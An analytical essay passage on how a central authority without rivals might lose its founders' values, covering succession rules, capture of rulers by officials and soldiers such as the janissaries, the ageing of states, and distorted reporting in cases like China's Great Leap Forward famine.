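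Retirement rules may strengthen a leader. In China, strict age limits forced many lower officials out together, and the resulting vacancies seem to have increased the general secretary's influence over which alternates became full members of the Central Committee. Leaders can also become strong enough to remove rules that limit their own time in office. China abolished its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 under Xi Jinping, who began a third term in 2023, although Svolik's book had given the country as an example of regular, institutionalised changes of leadership.

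### Choosing heirs by birth

Naming a successor is dangerous for a ruler because the successor gains followers and a reason to seize power early. Refusing to name one is also dangerous, because officials who don't know who will protect them after the ruler dies may prefer to replace him sooner. The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems. Everyone at court knows who comes next, and the heir is usually a generation younger than the king, so he can wait more patiently than a brother, who may die before the king does.

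Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) tested the idea in *Delivering Stability*, with data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Fewer monarchs were deposed in states with primogeniture than in states with other arrangements, such as election by nobles or inheritance by brothers. Stable kingdoms may have found it easier to adopt the rule, which would exaggerate its effect. But the mechanism is convincing, and Kokkonen and Sundell find a similar pattern among today's absolute monarchies.

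They also report that by 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or succumbed to foreign enemies. Poland-Lithuania, which elected its kings, ceased to exist in 1795 after its neighbours divided it up. A central authority without rivals couldn't rely on this selection between states to correct a bad succession rule.

Hereditary succession is a poor way to select able rulers. Charles II of Spain, whose ancestors had married their relatives for generations, was ill for most of his life, and his childless death in 1700 set off a European war over who should succeed him. In *History's Masters* (2025), Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer used this kind of intermarriage to measure how much a ruler's ability matters. Inbreeding made heirs less able on average, and its extent was mostly unrelated to how well their states were doing at the time. States did worse under these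 less able rulers, but only where the ruler's power was largely unconstrained. A central authority could create that situation for the whole world.

Primogeniture protects the ruler's position better than it protects his values. When Henry VIII of England died in 1547, his son Edward VI made the country firmly Protestant. Edward died in 1553, and his half-sister Mary restored Catholicism. Within a year of Mary's death in 1558, her half-sister Elizabeth had made England Protestant again. All three inherited the throne in the lawful order, and an attempt in 1553 to put the Protestant Lady Jane Grey there instead of Mary collapsed in days. The rule worked as intended, but it didn't select monarchs for their beliefs, and England's official religion changed twice in about six years. When the top post is hereditary and held by one person, the beliefs of a single child can decide what the whole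 institution enforces.

### Does a new ruler bring new values?

Some writers regard succession as the main source of ideological change in communist states, and the economist Bryan Caplan bases an argument about lasting totalitarianism on this view. The best-known cases are consistent with this view. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and China turned towards markets little more than two years after Mao's. Vietnam adopted its market reforms in December 1986, five months after its long-serving party leader, Lê Duẩn, died.

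But leaders also changed course while they stayed in office. Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, and Stalin abandoned that policy at the end of the decade when he forcibly collectivised farms. Mao launched both the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. New leaders also don't always bring change. The Soviet Union changed leaders in 1982 and 1984 without much change in its ideology, and power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice without a break like China's after Mao. Succession seems to give new leaders a chance to reverse policies their predecessors would have defended, if they want to.

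Some statistical evidence suggests that individual autocrats matter. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who found that economic growth changes significantly after an autocrat dies but not after a democratic leader does. Growth doesn't measure ideology, but a new autocrat is unlikely to change the economy's course without changing any policies.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. Most dictators lose power in some other way before old age can kill them, so ending ageing would do less to keep dictatorships in place than the importance of succession might suggest.

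This doesn't refute the claim about communist states, because an average can hide a few very long reigns. Suppose that 98 of 100 dictators face a 10 per cent risk of removal each year, while the other two are secure enough to face only 1 per cent. Another 3 per cent of each group die naturally each year. The insecure rulers then last 7.7 years on average and the secure ones 25. Without natural death, those figures would be ten years and 100. The average across all the dictators would rise only from about eight years to about twelve, even though two countries would keep the same ruler for a century on average.

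Communist leaders were more like the secure pair. Of the seven men usually counted as leaders of the Soviet Union, five died in office, and only Khrushchev lost his post to a vote of his colleagues. Mao also died in office. Ending ageing could have delayed a change of leader in such regimes by decades. A central authority that met Bostrom's condition, and could prevent any internal challenge to its constitution, would probably be in the same position. Sandberg's average is therefore reassuring about ordinary dictators but much less so about a ruler who might hold power over the whole world.

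An ageless ruler would not be enough to keep an institution's values fixed. Human immortality would reduce drift from generational change, but Forethought lists it as one of four developments that together might stabilise the world's values by default. The others are mature technology and two conditions on how AI systems behave. The ruler could still change his mind, as Mao and Stalin did, and his officials would go on competing for his favour.

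## How do factions and enforcers take over the authority they serve?

Even a ruler who never died would need people to collect taxes, keep records and fight for him. Those people can come to control the institution, even if none of them takes the top post.

### Michels and the party officials

The sociologist Robert Michels described how such a takeover can happen without violence. He belonged to the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907, and in *Political Parties* (1911) he asked why a small group of leaders ran a party committed to equality and mass participation. He called his answer the iron law of oligarchy. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* quotes his summary: "Who says organization says oligarchy."

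He argues that hundreds of thousands of members can't all negotiate with an employer or draft a bill, so they elect people to do it full time. These officials learn the party's finances and rules, run its newspapers and get better at speaking and bargaining, while the members who are supposed to supervise them spend the day in a factory. After a few terms the officials are hard to replace, because nobody else knows the job. An official who meets opposition can threaten to resign, and the members often give way.

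The officials' interests change too. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticises Michels but accepts that workers who become full-time politicians typically stop being working class. A former metalworker who would have to return to the foundry if the government banned the party has good reason to avoid risks. According to *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, Michels thought labour party leaders had an interest in the survival and growth of the organisation itself.

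The metalworker may have had the same views as everyone else when he was elected and changed them later. In the Price equation, that change counts as transmission rather than selection for office, and choosing officials by lot wouldn't prevent it if they then stayed in post for many years.

In August 1914 the SPD's deputies voted to fund the war, after years of opposing militarism. They did so partly because they feared the government would otherwise suppress the party, as Michels might have predicted. But many ordinary members supported the war too, so the vote doesn't prove that the officials were acting against the members' wishes.

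Jacobin calls the pattern a tendency, which seems a better word than "law" because researchers have found exceptions. The best known is the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman reported that it had two lasting internal parties that regularly replaced each other in office through elections. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together, so an opposition could organise through their clubs and friendships without the officials' help. Officers also earned little more than members did, so they had less to lose if they were voted out. In 2000, Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman described local unions in California that had become militant again after long periods of caution. These locals had usually been through a political crisis, hired staff with experience in other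 movements and received help from their national union.

A central authority could copy the printers by allowing organised parties to compete for its offices, as Bostrom's democratic world republic presumably would. Copying the Californian locals would be harder, because a world government has no higher body to send it help. In 1917, SPD members who opposed the war founded a rival party, a remedy that a central authority rules out.

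### The janissaries

Michels's officials had expertise but no weapons. The janissaries, the standing infantry of the Ottoman sultans, had both.

The Janissary corps existed by the reign of Murad I (1362–1389), when it served as a royal bodyguard, according to Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history*. In its classic form, the sultan's agents took boys from Christian families, mainly in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers. They were legally the sultan's slaves and could not marry or practise a trade while they served, which left them entirely dependent on him.

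These rules didn't keep the corps out of politics. In 1512 the janissaries helped force Bayezid II to abdicate in favour of his son Selim, whom they preferred. The sultan relied on them for his safety, and no one else in the capital could match them. Europe's great powers had no comparable standing armies until the second half of the seventeenth century, so their rulers could reform their forces with less fear of the soldiers they already had.

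The rules then weakened one by one. Sultans relaxed the ban on marriage during the sixteenth century, and by its last decades the sons of janissaries were joining the corps. The corps grew from about 7,900 men in 1527 to 13,600 in 1574 and 37,600 in 1609, partly because a long war with the Habsburgs required more infantry with firearms. In the 1580s the government cut the silver in its coins by almost half, which reduced the value of soldiers' pay. Many janissaries worked as craftsmen or shopkeepers to make up the difference. When the treasury paid them in the debased coins in 1589, they revolted, and Murad III handed the official they blamed over to be killed.

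By the end of the seventeenth century the levy of Christian boys had mostly lapsed. Membership in the Janissary corps now brought a salary, tax privileges and the corps' protection in disputes, and a father could often arrange a place for his son. The payroll eventually had more than 100,000 names, many of men who never fought.

In 1622 soldiers deposed and killed the Ottoman sultan Osman II, amid rumours that he meant to raise a new army to replace them. Janissaries also helped depose Ibrahim in 1648, Mehmed IV in 1687, Mustafa II in 1703 and Ahmed III in 1730. Each time another member of the same family took the throne. The janissaries had no need to abolish the dynasty, since they could remove any sultan who threatened them, and for much of this period a new sultan was expected to pay them a bonus when he took power.

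In the 1790s Selim III created a separate army on European lines. Rebels deposed him in May 1807, and his cousin Mustafa IV replaced him. The next year a provincial strongman, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, marched on the capital to restore Selim, but Mustafa IV's men killed Selim first, and Mahmud II became sultan. Mahmud then prepared for eighteen years, and the historian John Dunn (2023) describes how he isolated the janissaries, won over religious leaders and created a new artillery corps trained in Western methods. When the janissaries rebelled on 14 June 1826, Mahmud's forces killed thousands of them, and he abolished the corps.

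Foreign Exchanges gives the traditional reading of this history, in which corruption and degradation ruined what had once been the most feared fighting force in Europe and made it an obstacle to reform. The historian Baki Tezcan disagrees in *The Second Ottoman Empire*. He argues that sultans had tried to build an absolute monarchy, and that the soldiers and jurists who deposed them were limiting royal power. He takes up Walter Andrews and Mehmet Kalpaklı's comparison with England, where historians widely accept that the strong Tudor monarchy gave way to a limited one under the Stuarts. Few historians call that change decay, even though the English killed one Stuart king and drove out another.

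Many janissaries were also tradesmen, so their revolts could express the grievances of ordinary townspeople. The essay *A Second Ottoman Empire* describes viziers, jurists and urban notables who also claimed a legitimate place in politics, alongside the sultan and sometimes against him.

Both readings may be partly right. The janissaries restrained sultans, and they used the same power to protect their pay and block the creation of a better army. On either reading, control passed from the institution's designers to people it employed. The designers would have called this capture, but their subjects had no obvious reason to prefer an absolute ruler with an obedient army. Mahmud's victory over the janissaries left fewer people able to stop him.

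The Ottomans also had strong neighbours throughout. In the peace of 1606 they recognised the Habsburg emperor as the sultan's equal, and *Ottoman Crisis and Adaptation, 1566-1768* describes their war against Safavid Iran at about the same time. War helped the corps expand, but later defeats gave sultans a strong reason to get rid of it. An authority without enemies might need fewer soldiers, but it would also have less reason to confront them.

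### China's secure emperors and weak state

Imperial China is probably the closest large example of a regime with few equals. For long periods, no neighbour approached it in population or wealth. In *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, Wang (2022) studied its nearly 300 emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 and found that they eventually became safer while their state weakened.

In the late Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, the chance that elites would depose an emperor rose to almost 50 per cent. It was much lower from the Song dynasty (founded in 960) onwards, and by the eighteenth century the average reign had reached almost 20 years. Meanwhile, taxes fell from over 15 per cent of the economy in the early Song to almost 1 per cent under the Qing, the last dynasty (1644–1911).

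Wang explains both trends with what he calls the sovereign's dilemma. An elite that can act together can build a strong state, but it can also overthrow the ruler. Under the Tang, several hundred noble clans had intermarried for centuries and shared an interest in the central government. A rebellion in the late ninth century killed off these clans. Song emperors then expanded the competitive civil service examinations, which brought in men from scattered local families with fewer ties to each other.

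Emperors also divided the elite deliberately. When Emperor Shenzong (1067–1085) promoted reformers to strengthen the army and treasury, his personnel minister advised him to have "people of different opinions stirring each other up". Shenzong kept the reformers' opponents in office, which secured his own control but undermined the reform. Local families gained influence over local government, and those whose sons passed the examinations could use their posts to resist central taxation. Unlike the ruler in the vizier model, who fears ability, Wang's emperors feared cohesion, so they could employ very able officials as long as those officials distrusted one another.

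Wang's measurements are open to question. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, which compares datasets, includes a study that found no long-run trend in how long Chinese rulers lasted. That finding may be compatible with Wang's results, because fewer depositions don't lengthen the average reign much if most rulers die of illness.

In *Size and dynastic decline* (2014), the economist Tuan-Hwee Sng gives a different reason for the low taxes. A ruler of a large country can't watch distant officials closely, so they extort money from taxpayers for themselves. Taxpayers would revolt if the ruler also taxed them heavily, so he has to keep taxes low. Economic growth can make this worse because it gives officials more to take.

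In an earlier draft, Sng (2011) notes that when rebels captured a city about 1,000 kilometres from Beijing in 1853, the news took eight days to arrive. The land tax per person was higher near the capital than far from it, even after allowing for regional differences. China's population grew from under 150 million to over 400 million between 1650 and 1850, yet tax revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then declined. The state was spending less on public goods by the second half of that century, before the rebellions and other troubles that began in 1796. Sng cites an estimate that corruption in 1873 cost the equivalent of 22 per cent of agricultural output. Another agency to watch the officials wouldn't have solved the problem, because the emperor would have had to watch that agency too.

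A third explanation comes from Ma and Rubin's *Paradox of Power*. An absolute ruler can't credibly promise not to confiscate his tax collectors' money. He may therefore choose to pay them little, demand little revenue and let them keep extra taxes that he doesn't monitor, because not knowing what they collect protects their income better than a promise would.

Distance can't be the full explanation, because Song China was also huge and taxed far more heavily. But Sng's regional pattern is hard to explain by a divided elite alone. Better surveillance would help a future authority with Sng's problem but not with the other two, because the ruler in Wang's account would still fear a united elite, and the ruler in Ma and Rubin's has a reason not to invest in surveillance at all.

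It is less clear that having few rivals caused the weakness. Sng and Moriguchi compared Qing China with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who also faced little foreign threat. Japan's tax revenue grew with its population, while China's shrank after 1750 even as its population grew. This fits the view that China's size caused the weakness, though the shoguns still had more than 200 feudal lords to worry about at home.

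China was also never entirely safe. The Jurchen Jin drove the Song out of northern China in the 1120s, and the Mongols conquered the south by 1279. The Qing rulers were Manchu outsiders who took Beijing in 1644. They came closest to having no rivals after destroying the Dzungars, the last great steppe power, in the 1750s. Revenue was already falling by then, so this security can't have started the decline, although it may have made it easier to tolerate.

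Wang attributes the end of imperial China to a state too weak to respond to foreign attack and rebellion. Without the foreign attacks, perhaps it could have lasted much longer. But a central authority that raised only 1 per cent of its economy in taxes might be too poor to do its job. In Bostrom's example, the authority would need to tax the workers who never rest and subsidise the hobbyists, and local officials might keep the money.

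### How capture proceeds

The two empires suggest a rough sequence:

1. The ruler comes to depend on soldiers or administrators whom he can't quickly replace.
2. They gain an income he doesn't control, such as the janissaries' shops or the unofficial taxes of Qing officials.
3. They start to decide who joins them, often in favour of their own children.
4. They become able to block any reform that threatens their position.

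Some historians tell a similar story about the nomenklatura, the holders of party-approved posts in the Soviet Union.

Capture does not require every step. The janissaries helped remove Bayezid II before most of them had businesses or heirs. The mamluks, the slave-soldiers of Egypt's rulers, seized power in 1250 and generally kept their sons out of the corps for more than two centuries afterwards. Entry to the Chinese civil service was also fairly open. Sng's draft cites Ho Ping-ti's finding that 37.2 per cent of top degree holders under the Qing came from commoner families. Dependence alone seems to be enough for capture. Private income and inherited places give the captors more to lose, which probably makes capture harder to reverse.

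A ruler can protect himself against one force by maintaining a second. Mahmud could destroy the janissaries because he had loyal gunners, but he then depended on the gunners and the new army. A ruler can also keep his servants divided, as Chinese emperors did, but this weakens the state. If AI systems replaced soldiers, the ruler would depend on whoever controlled those systems.

### Do states weaken with age?

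*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) examines whether premodern states became more likely to end as they got older. It uses a much larger sample than two empires, which could easily be chosen to fit a theory. It measures the hazard rate, which is the risk that a state that has survived to a given age will end soon afterwards. If 100 states reach age 50 and five end within the next ten years, the hazard rate at that age is 5 per cent per decade.

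Their main dataset, MOROS, contained 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, says in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that they also used 291 polities from Seshat, a separate historical database. In both datasets, the risk rose over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off at a high rate. Hanson cites the study as evidence that states rot. An earlier study had found no effect of age, but Kemp points out in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that it covered only 42 empires, all before AD 600.

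The definition of a state's end matters here because MOROS counts complete collapses, coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, and Rome's change from a republic to an empire. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded dynasties. According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre, they have also recorded dates under a stricter definition, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

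The levelling off could happen even if old states keep getting weaker. *Human life is unlimited* (2018), a discussion of extreme old age, explains how this can happen with people. Those who reach 120 were probably sturdier all along than most of those who reached 110, so the average risk of death can stay constant even if each person's risk keeps rising. The same could be true of states. The invented example below starts with equal numbers of fragile and sturdy states, and both kinds become more vulnerable every century.

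| Century of the state's life | Risk for fragile states | Risk for sturdy states | Average risk among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Second | 70% | 20% | 38% |
| Third | 90% | 30% | 40% |
| Fourth | 100% | 40% | 42% |

The average risk rises quickly and then almost stops rising, because by the third century most of the fragile states are gone. This mixture of states can hide ageing but can't produce a false sign of it, since if each state's risk stayed constant, the fragile ones would end first and the average would fall. The rise over the first two centuries therefore suggests that at least some states become more vulnerable as they age. Alternatively, historians may have missed many states that failed young, which would make new states look safer than they were.

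Even if the ageing is real, the hazard rate doesn't identify its cause. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental degradation, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes. Capture might contribute to the last two, but exhausted soil would produce the same curve. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of those colleagues, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. This is plausible, but the ages at which societies ended can't confirm it.

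The largest states are the most relevant to an authority without rivals, because few neighbours could conquer them. *Cliopatria*, a database of historical polities, shows that most large states, including the very largest, lasted only a few centuries. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a simulation of Old World states in which 30 per cent ended in internal crisis and neighbours annexed the rest, but all of the largest ended in internal crisis. However, the model assumes that all agrarian states eventually produce more would-be members of the elite than they have places for, and it includes little else that could end a state too big to conquer.

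How long a state lasts is also a poor guide to whether it kept its founders' values. The Ottoman dynasty ruled for about six centuries and would look stable in a dataset of when states began and ended, but for two of those centuries its own infantry could depose the sultan.

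## What does a ruler without rivals fail to learn?

A ruler can fill every post with loyal people and still get bad results, because he has to act on reports from officials who want to please him. Rivals would correct some of those reports. An opposition party has a reason to publicise a failed harvest, and a richer neighbour makes it harder to claim that a failing policy works.

### How reports change on the way up

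Suppose a district harvests 100 tonnes of grain. Five levels of officials pass the figure upwards, and each adds only 10 per cent to look slightly better than its peers. The ruler hears that the district produced 100 × 1.1⁵ tonnes, or about 161. If he takes 30 per cent of that figure, he takes 48 tonnes and leaves the farmers 52, instead of the 70 they would have kept if the figure had been accurate.

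The ruler can't recover the true harvest from the report because he doesn't know how much each level adds. If he knew that every level added exactly 10 per cent, he could divide by 1.61. But if each level adds anything from nothing to 20 per cent, a report of 161 tonnes could mean a true harvest of anywhere between 65 and 161 tonnes. Officials may also understate the harvest, to keep some of the grain or to get an easier target next year, so he can't be sure which way to correct the figure.

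Threats can make this worse. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe describes what he calls the dictator's dilemma. The more power a dictator has over people, the more reason they have to profess support, and the less he learns from hearing it. The economist Timur Kuran calls their behaviour preference falsification, publicly stating views one does not hold because of social or political pressure. Officials do it too. A county secretary who doubts the harvest figures may repeat them anyway because he has seen what happened to colleagues who expressed doubts.

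### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly raise China's output of grain and steel. By then the state controlled food production, storage and distribution. Villagers ate in communal kitchens and could not keep private stores of grain or move away. Grain production per person fell about 15 per cent in 1959. Between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside, died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, according to estimates cited in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

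Local officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "satellites", and the *People's Daily* printed hundreds of articles celebrating them. Official reports inflated national grain output by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959, according to figures from the sociologist Andrew Walder cited in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025). With five levels of officials, an average exaggeration of only about 13 per cent per level would produce the 1958 figure, and about 10 per cent the 1959 figure. The state claimed most of any surplus, so officials who had reported an imaginary one then had to deliver real grain. They accused farmers of hiding it and ransacked their homes.

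Ambition may explain some of this. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Alternates had more to gain from impressing their superiors, because full membership brought much greater status and power, while full members had little chance of rising further. Under alternates, the excess procurement ratio (a measure of how much grain a province handed over beyond what it could spare) was about 3 per cent higher, and about 1.1 more people per thousand died. Kung and Chen concluded that political rank explained almost 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

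Those figures are no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had already tested the question with a different design, comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The difference in procurement near that line was three times the average difference between the two groups. This supports the original idea, but one of the same researchers wrote it, and the journal's editors also refer readers to a re-examination by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao.

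Fear may have mattered as much as ambition. In 1957 the party had purged nearly half a million alleged rightists, many of them officials who had criticised its policies, including its grain purchases. He and Wu collected the number of victims in about 1,400 counties and followed those counties through the famine. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to be left with too little grain after the state had taken its share, and its death rate was about 8 per cent higher. Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to exaggerate output. He and Wu found no evidence that the purge increased turnover among county party secretaries, so the purge seems to have worked mainly by frightening the officials who remained.

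Heavily purged counties might have differed in other ways that made famine worse. He and Wu control for population, weather, productivity and party membership. They also use accidental differences in when the Communists took each county during the civil war. Counties taken slightly later had more purge victims and, years afterwards, more famine deaths.

### Lying or rigid quotas

Meng, Qian and Yared emphasise instead how unevenly food was distributed. They estimate that after procurement in 1959 the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what they think people needed to survive. If so, tens of millions could starve only because some villages had far less than others. In 19 provinces, they found that death rates during the famine were higher where farms produced more food per person, which was not true in normal years. They feared that the official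 harvest figures were false, so they estimated production from weather, land and population. In 1990 census data from 511 counties, they also found that fewer people born around the time of the famine had survived where natural conditions were better for growing grain.

They argue this happened because the government fixed each region's quota before the harvest, often from figures two or more years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of food. In a normal year region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by 20 per cent. To equalise average consumption, the government takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year. The first two rows of the table show how much food people then have, and the last two extend the example to quotas that follow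 officials' reports.

| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest, fixed quotas | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest, fixed quotas | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Bad harvest, quotas follow honest reports | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Bad harvest, quotas follow reports of a normal harvest | 90 | 106 | 140 |

Even the bad harvest yields 336 tons, enough for everyone, but under fixed quotas the most productive region goes hungry. Flexible quotas prevent this if officials tell the truth. If they report a normal harvest instead, region A ends up with even less than under fixed quotas.

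Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths to rigid procurement. They regard over-reporting as a complementary cause, since exaggerating past harvests would have raised later quotas, but they argue that a system able to adjust procurement after the harvest would have avoided the worst. That is true only if the government could find out how large the harvest was. They also suggest that fixed quotas appealed to Beijing because officials gain less from misreporting when the quota doesn't depend on their reports. A government that can't trust its officials may therefore choose fixed quotas, which make a bad harvest deadly.

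He and Wu's 8 per cent and Meng and colleagues' 32 to 43 per cent measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which fault did more harm. The first is a difference between more and less purged counties, and it would miss any fear that affected every county equally. The second is an estimated share of all the deaths. The studies also disagree about how much food the villages had. He and Wu report that average retention fell below 165 kilograms of grain per person per year during the famine, or about 1,620 calories a day, well under the other study's estimate. If they are right, there is less need to explain the famine by inequality between regions, and the argument that rigid quotas were essential is weaker.

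Some accurate information did reach the top. In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai warned that famine was possible. The other leaders could have lowered that autumn's quotas, and most of the deaths were still to come. But Mao treated the warning as an attack and dismissed Peng, and many leaders blamed any shortfall on poor enforcement of collective farming. Two years earlier Mao himself had told party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain from the peasants, but in 1959 he would not believe that it was happening.

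### Checking growth from space

Outsiders can sometimes measure how much governments exaggerate economic growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite records of night-time light, which usually increases as an economy grows and is hard for governments to fake. If the same increase in light goes with a bigger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies, exaggeration is one possible reason.

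The study covers 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title. It estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true 2 per cent becomes 2.7. Over 21 years, an economy that grew by 52 per cent would appear to have grown by 75.

A draft by Martinez from April 2018 tests whether light follows growth differently in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration, such as more heavy industry or a different pace of village electrification. It finds that neither economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation nor electrification explains the gap. The gap also widens when governments have more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections or in years of low growth, which electrification does not easily explain. However, the satellites of that period measured very bright cities poorly, and the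 35 per cent figure is an average that need not apply to any particular country.

The study also doesn't show whether rulers believe their own figures. A government may inflate its growth rate for foreign investors while a few people at the top see more accurate numbers. In 2007 Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the GDP figures were unreliable. But he was looking for data his subordinates couldn't easily alter, which suggests that he had no accurate GDP figures of his own.

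A central authority over the whole world would make these checks harder. In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that autocracies avoid inflating trade figures, which third parties can verify, and mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption. A world authority would have no trading partners to contradict it. Satellites would still record its lights, but researchers would have no democracies to use as a baseline for how much growth a given amount of light normally represents.

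### What changes a doctrine that nobody can criticise

After the famine the Chinese government changed its policy more than its doctrine. It let households cook their own food again, and procurement fell from almost 30 per cent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. In its propaganda, it blamed the weather and corrupt local officials. Mass starvation is hard to ignore for ever, but most doctrines can fail less visibly. An authority that taxes non-stop work to protect leisure could be mistaken about what makes its people happy, and with no neighbour following a different policy, it might never find out.

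Doctrines still change under these conditions, and preference falsification can make the change sudden. Suppose ten officials privately doubt the official doctrine. One will say so regardless of the consequences. The second and third will each speak only after two others have, the fourth only after three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first official speaks and nobody follows. But if the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one predecessor, he joins the first, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten have spoken. A ruler who counted public statements would have seen 90 per cent support just before the change. Kuran used this kind of model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

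Doctrine can also become more extreme because officials compete to look loyal. If everyone praises a policy, an ambitious official has to praise it more, or apply it more harshly, to stand out. The record harvests reported in China in 1958 came partly from this kind of contest. Such a contest can continue even if no participant believes in the doctrine.

Hanson thinks something similar has happened to the whole world's culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay whose writer interviewed him, quotes his claim that nations first crushed hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, which then largely merged into a single elite culture. He argues that selection between cultures is weak because peace and wealth mean they hardly ever die out. Yet norms keep changing quickly, because activists and people seeking status push for new ones, mostly without regard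 to whether those norms help a culture survive. He agrees that technology and business practice, which individuals and firms can easily vary, are improving at record rates. He worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as those governing marriage and parenting.

Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He predicts that population will shrink, innovation will stop in perhaps 50 to 100 years, and high-fertility groups such as the Amish will eventually replace today's societies. There are about 400,000 Amish. If their population keeps doubling every twenty years, it will reach eight billion in a little under three centuries. To sustain that growth, they would have to find enough land and keep their children in the faith through more than fourteen doublings.

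Critics have questioned almost every step of Hanson's argument. One objection is that norms have changed in a consistent direction. Slavery became illegal almost everywhere, schooling spread, and parents in many countries came to hit their children less. Changes with no guiding pressure shouldn't be so consistent, and people may have adopted some of them because they saw that these made life better. This shows that Hanson is not describing drift in the narrow sense of chance copying, but it doesn't refute him. Competition for status could also push norms in a consistent direction, and that direction could still be bad.

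Falling fertility is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Births in France began to decline in the late eighteenth century, long before any global elite culture existed. They have since fallen in countries as different as Iran, Brazil and South Korea, where higher incomes, more schooling for girls, contraception and lower child mortality could explain the decline without a broken process of cultural evolution. The link from population to innovation is also uncertain. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson uses, says his results are not a forecast, and the anthropologist Robert Boyd argues that universities and research institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people.

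*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace liberal societies, selection between cultures is working as it should. Hanson's fear of losing liberal values comes from within the culture he says has gone wrong. This seems right, but it is hardly an objection for the founders of a central authority, who would also judge outcomes by their own values.

Hanson's argument applies more strongly to such an authority than to the present world. Today's states still differ considerably, and a person in one can see how others raise children or treat dissenters. An authority that suppressed every alternative would deliberately create the lack of variety that Hanson thinks arose by accident. Its officials could keep changing its doctrine to win status, and they would have no other society to compare with their own to see the harm. How fast this would happen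 is unknown, because Hanson describes a mechanism and some trends but doesn't measure the rate.

### Would AI fix the information problem?

Machines can already help a great deal with physical facts. Local officials in China used to report air pollution in their own cities, until the government installed monitors that sent readings straight to the centre. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu found that reported levels of one major pollutant rose by 35 per cent immediately after the switch, although the air itself had not suddenly got worse. Satellites and AI could estimate harvests in the same way, replacing five levels of exaggeration with one measurement. Officials may still tamper with the instruments, as some in Xi'an did by stuffing cotton yarn into monitoring equipment, but that is riskier than changing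 a number in a report.

Surveillance can also tell rulers what people think and plan, so they don't always need free elections or a free press to learn about discontent. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) analysed 13.2 billion posts on the Chinese social network Sina Weibo. They found that posts could predict protests a day ahead and corruption charges against particular officials a year ahead. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) found that digital surveillance in China led to more arrests of political activists, presumably because the authorities could identify them more easily.

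But these methods work best when people still speak fairly openly. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression leaves less information in the data an AI system learns from. He found that the more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurately AI systems detected content to censor. The loss of accuracy was larger in crises, when people suddenly said things they had kept to themselves. Wintrobe's dilemma therefore applies to an AI system trained on what people say in public, and more text from the same frightened population won't necessarily help.

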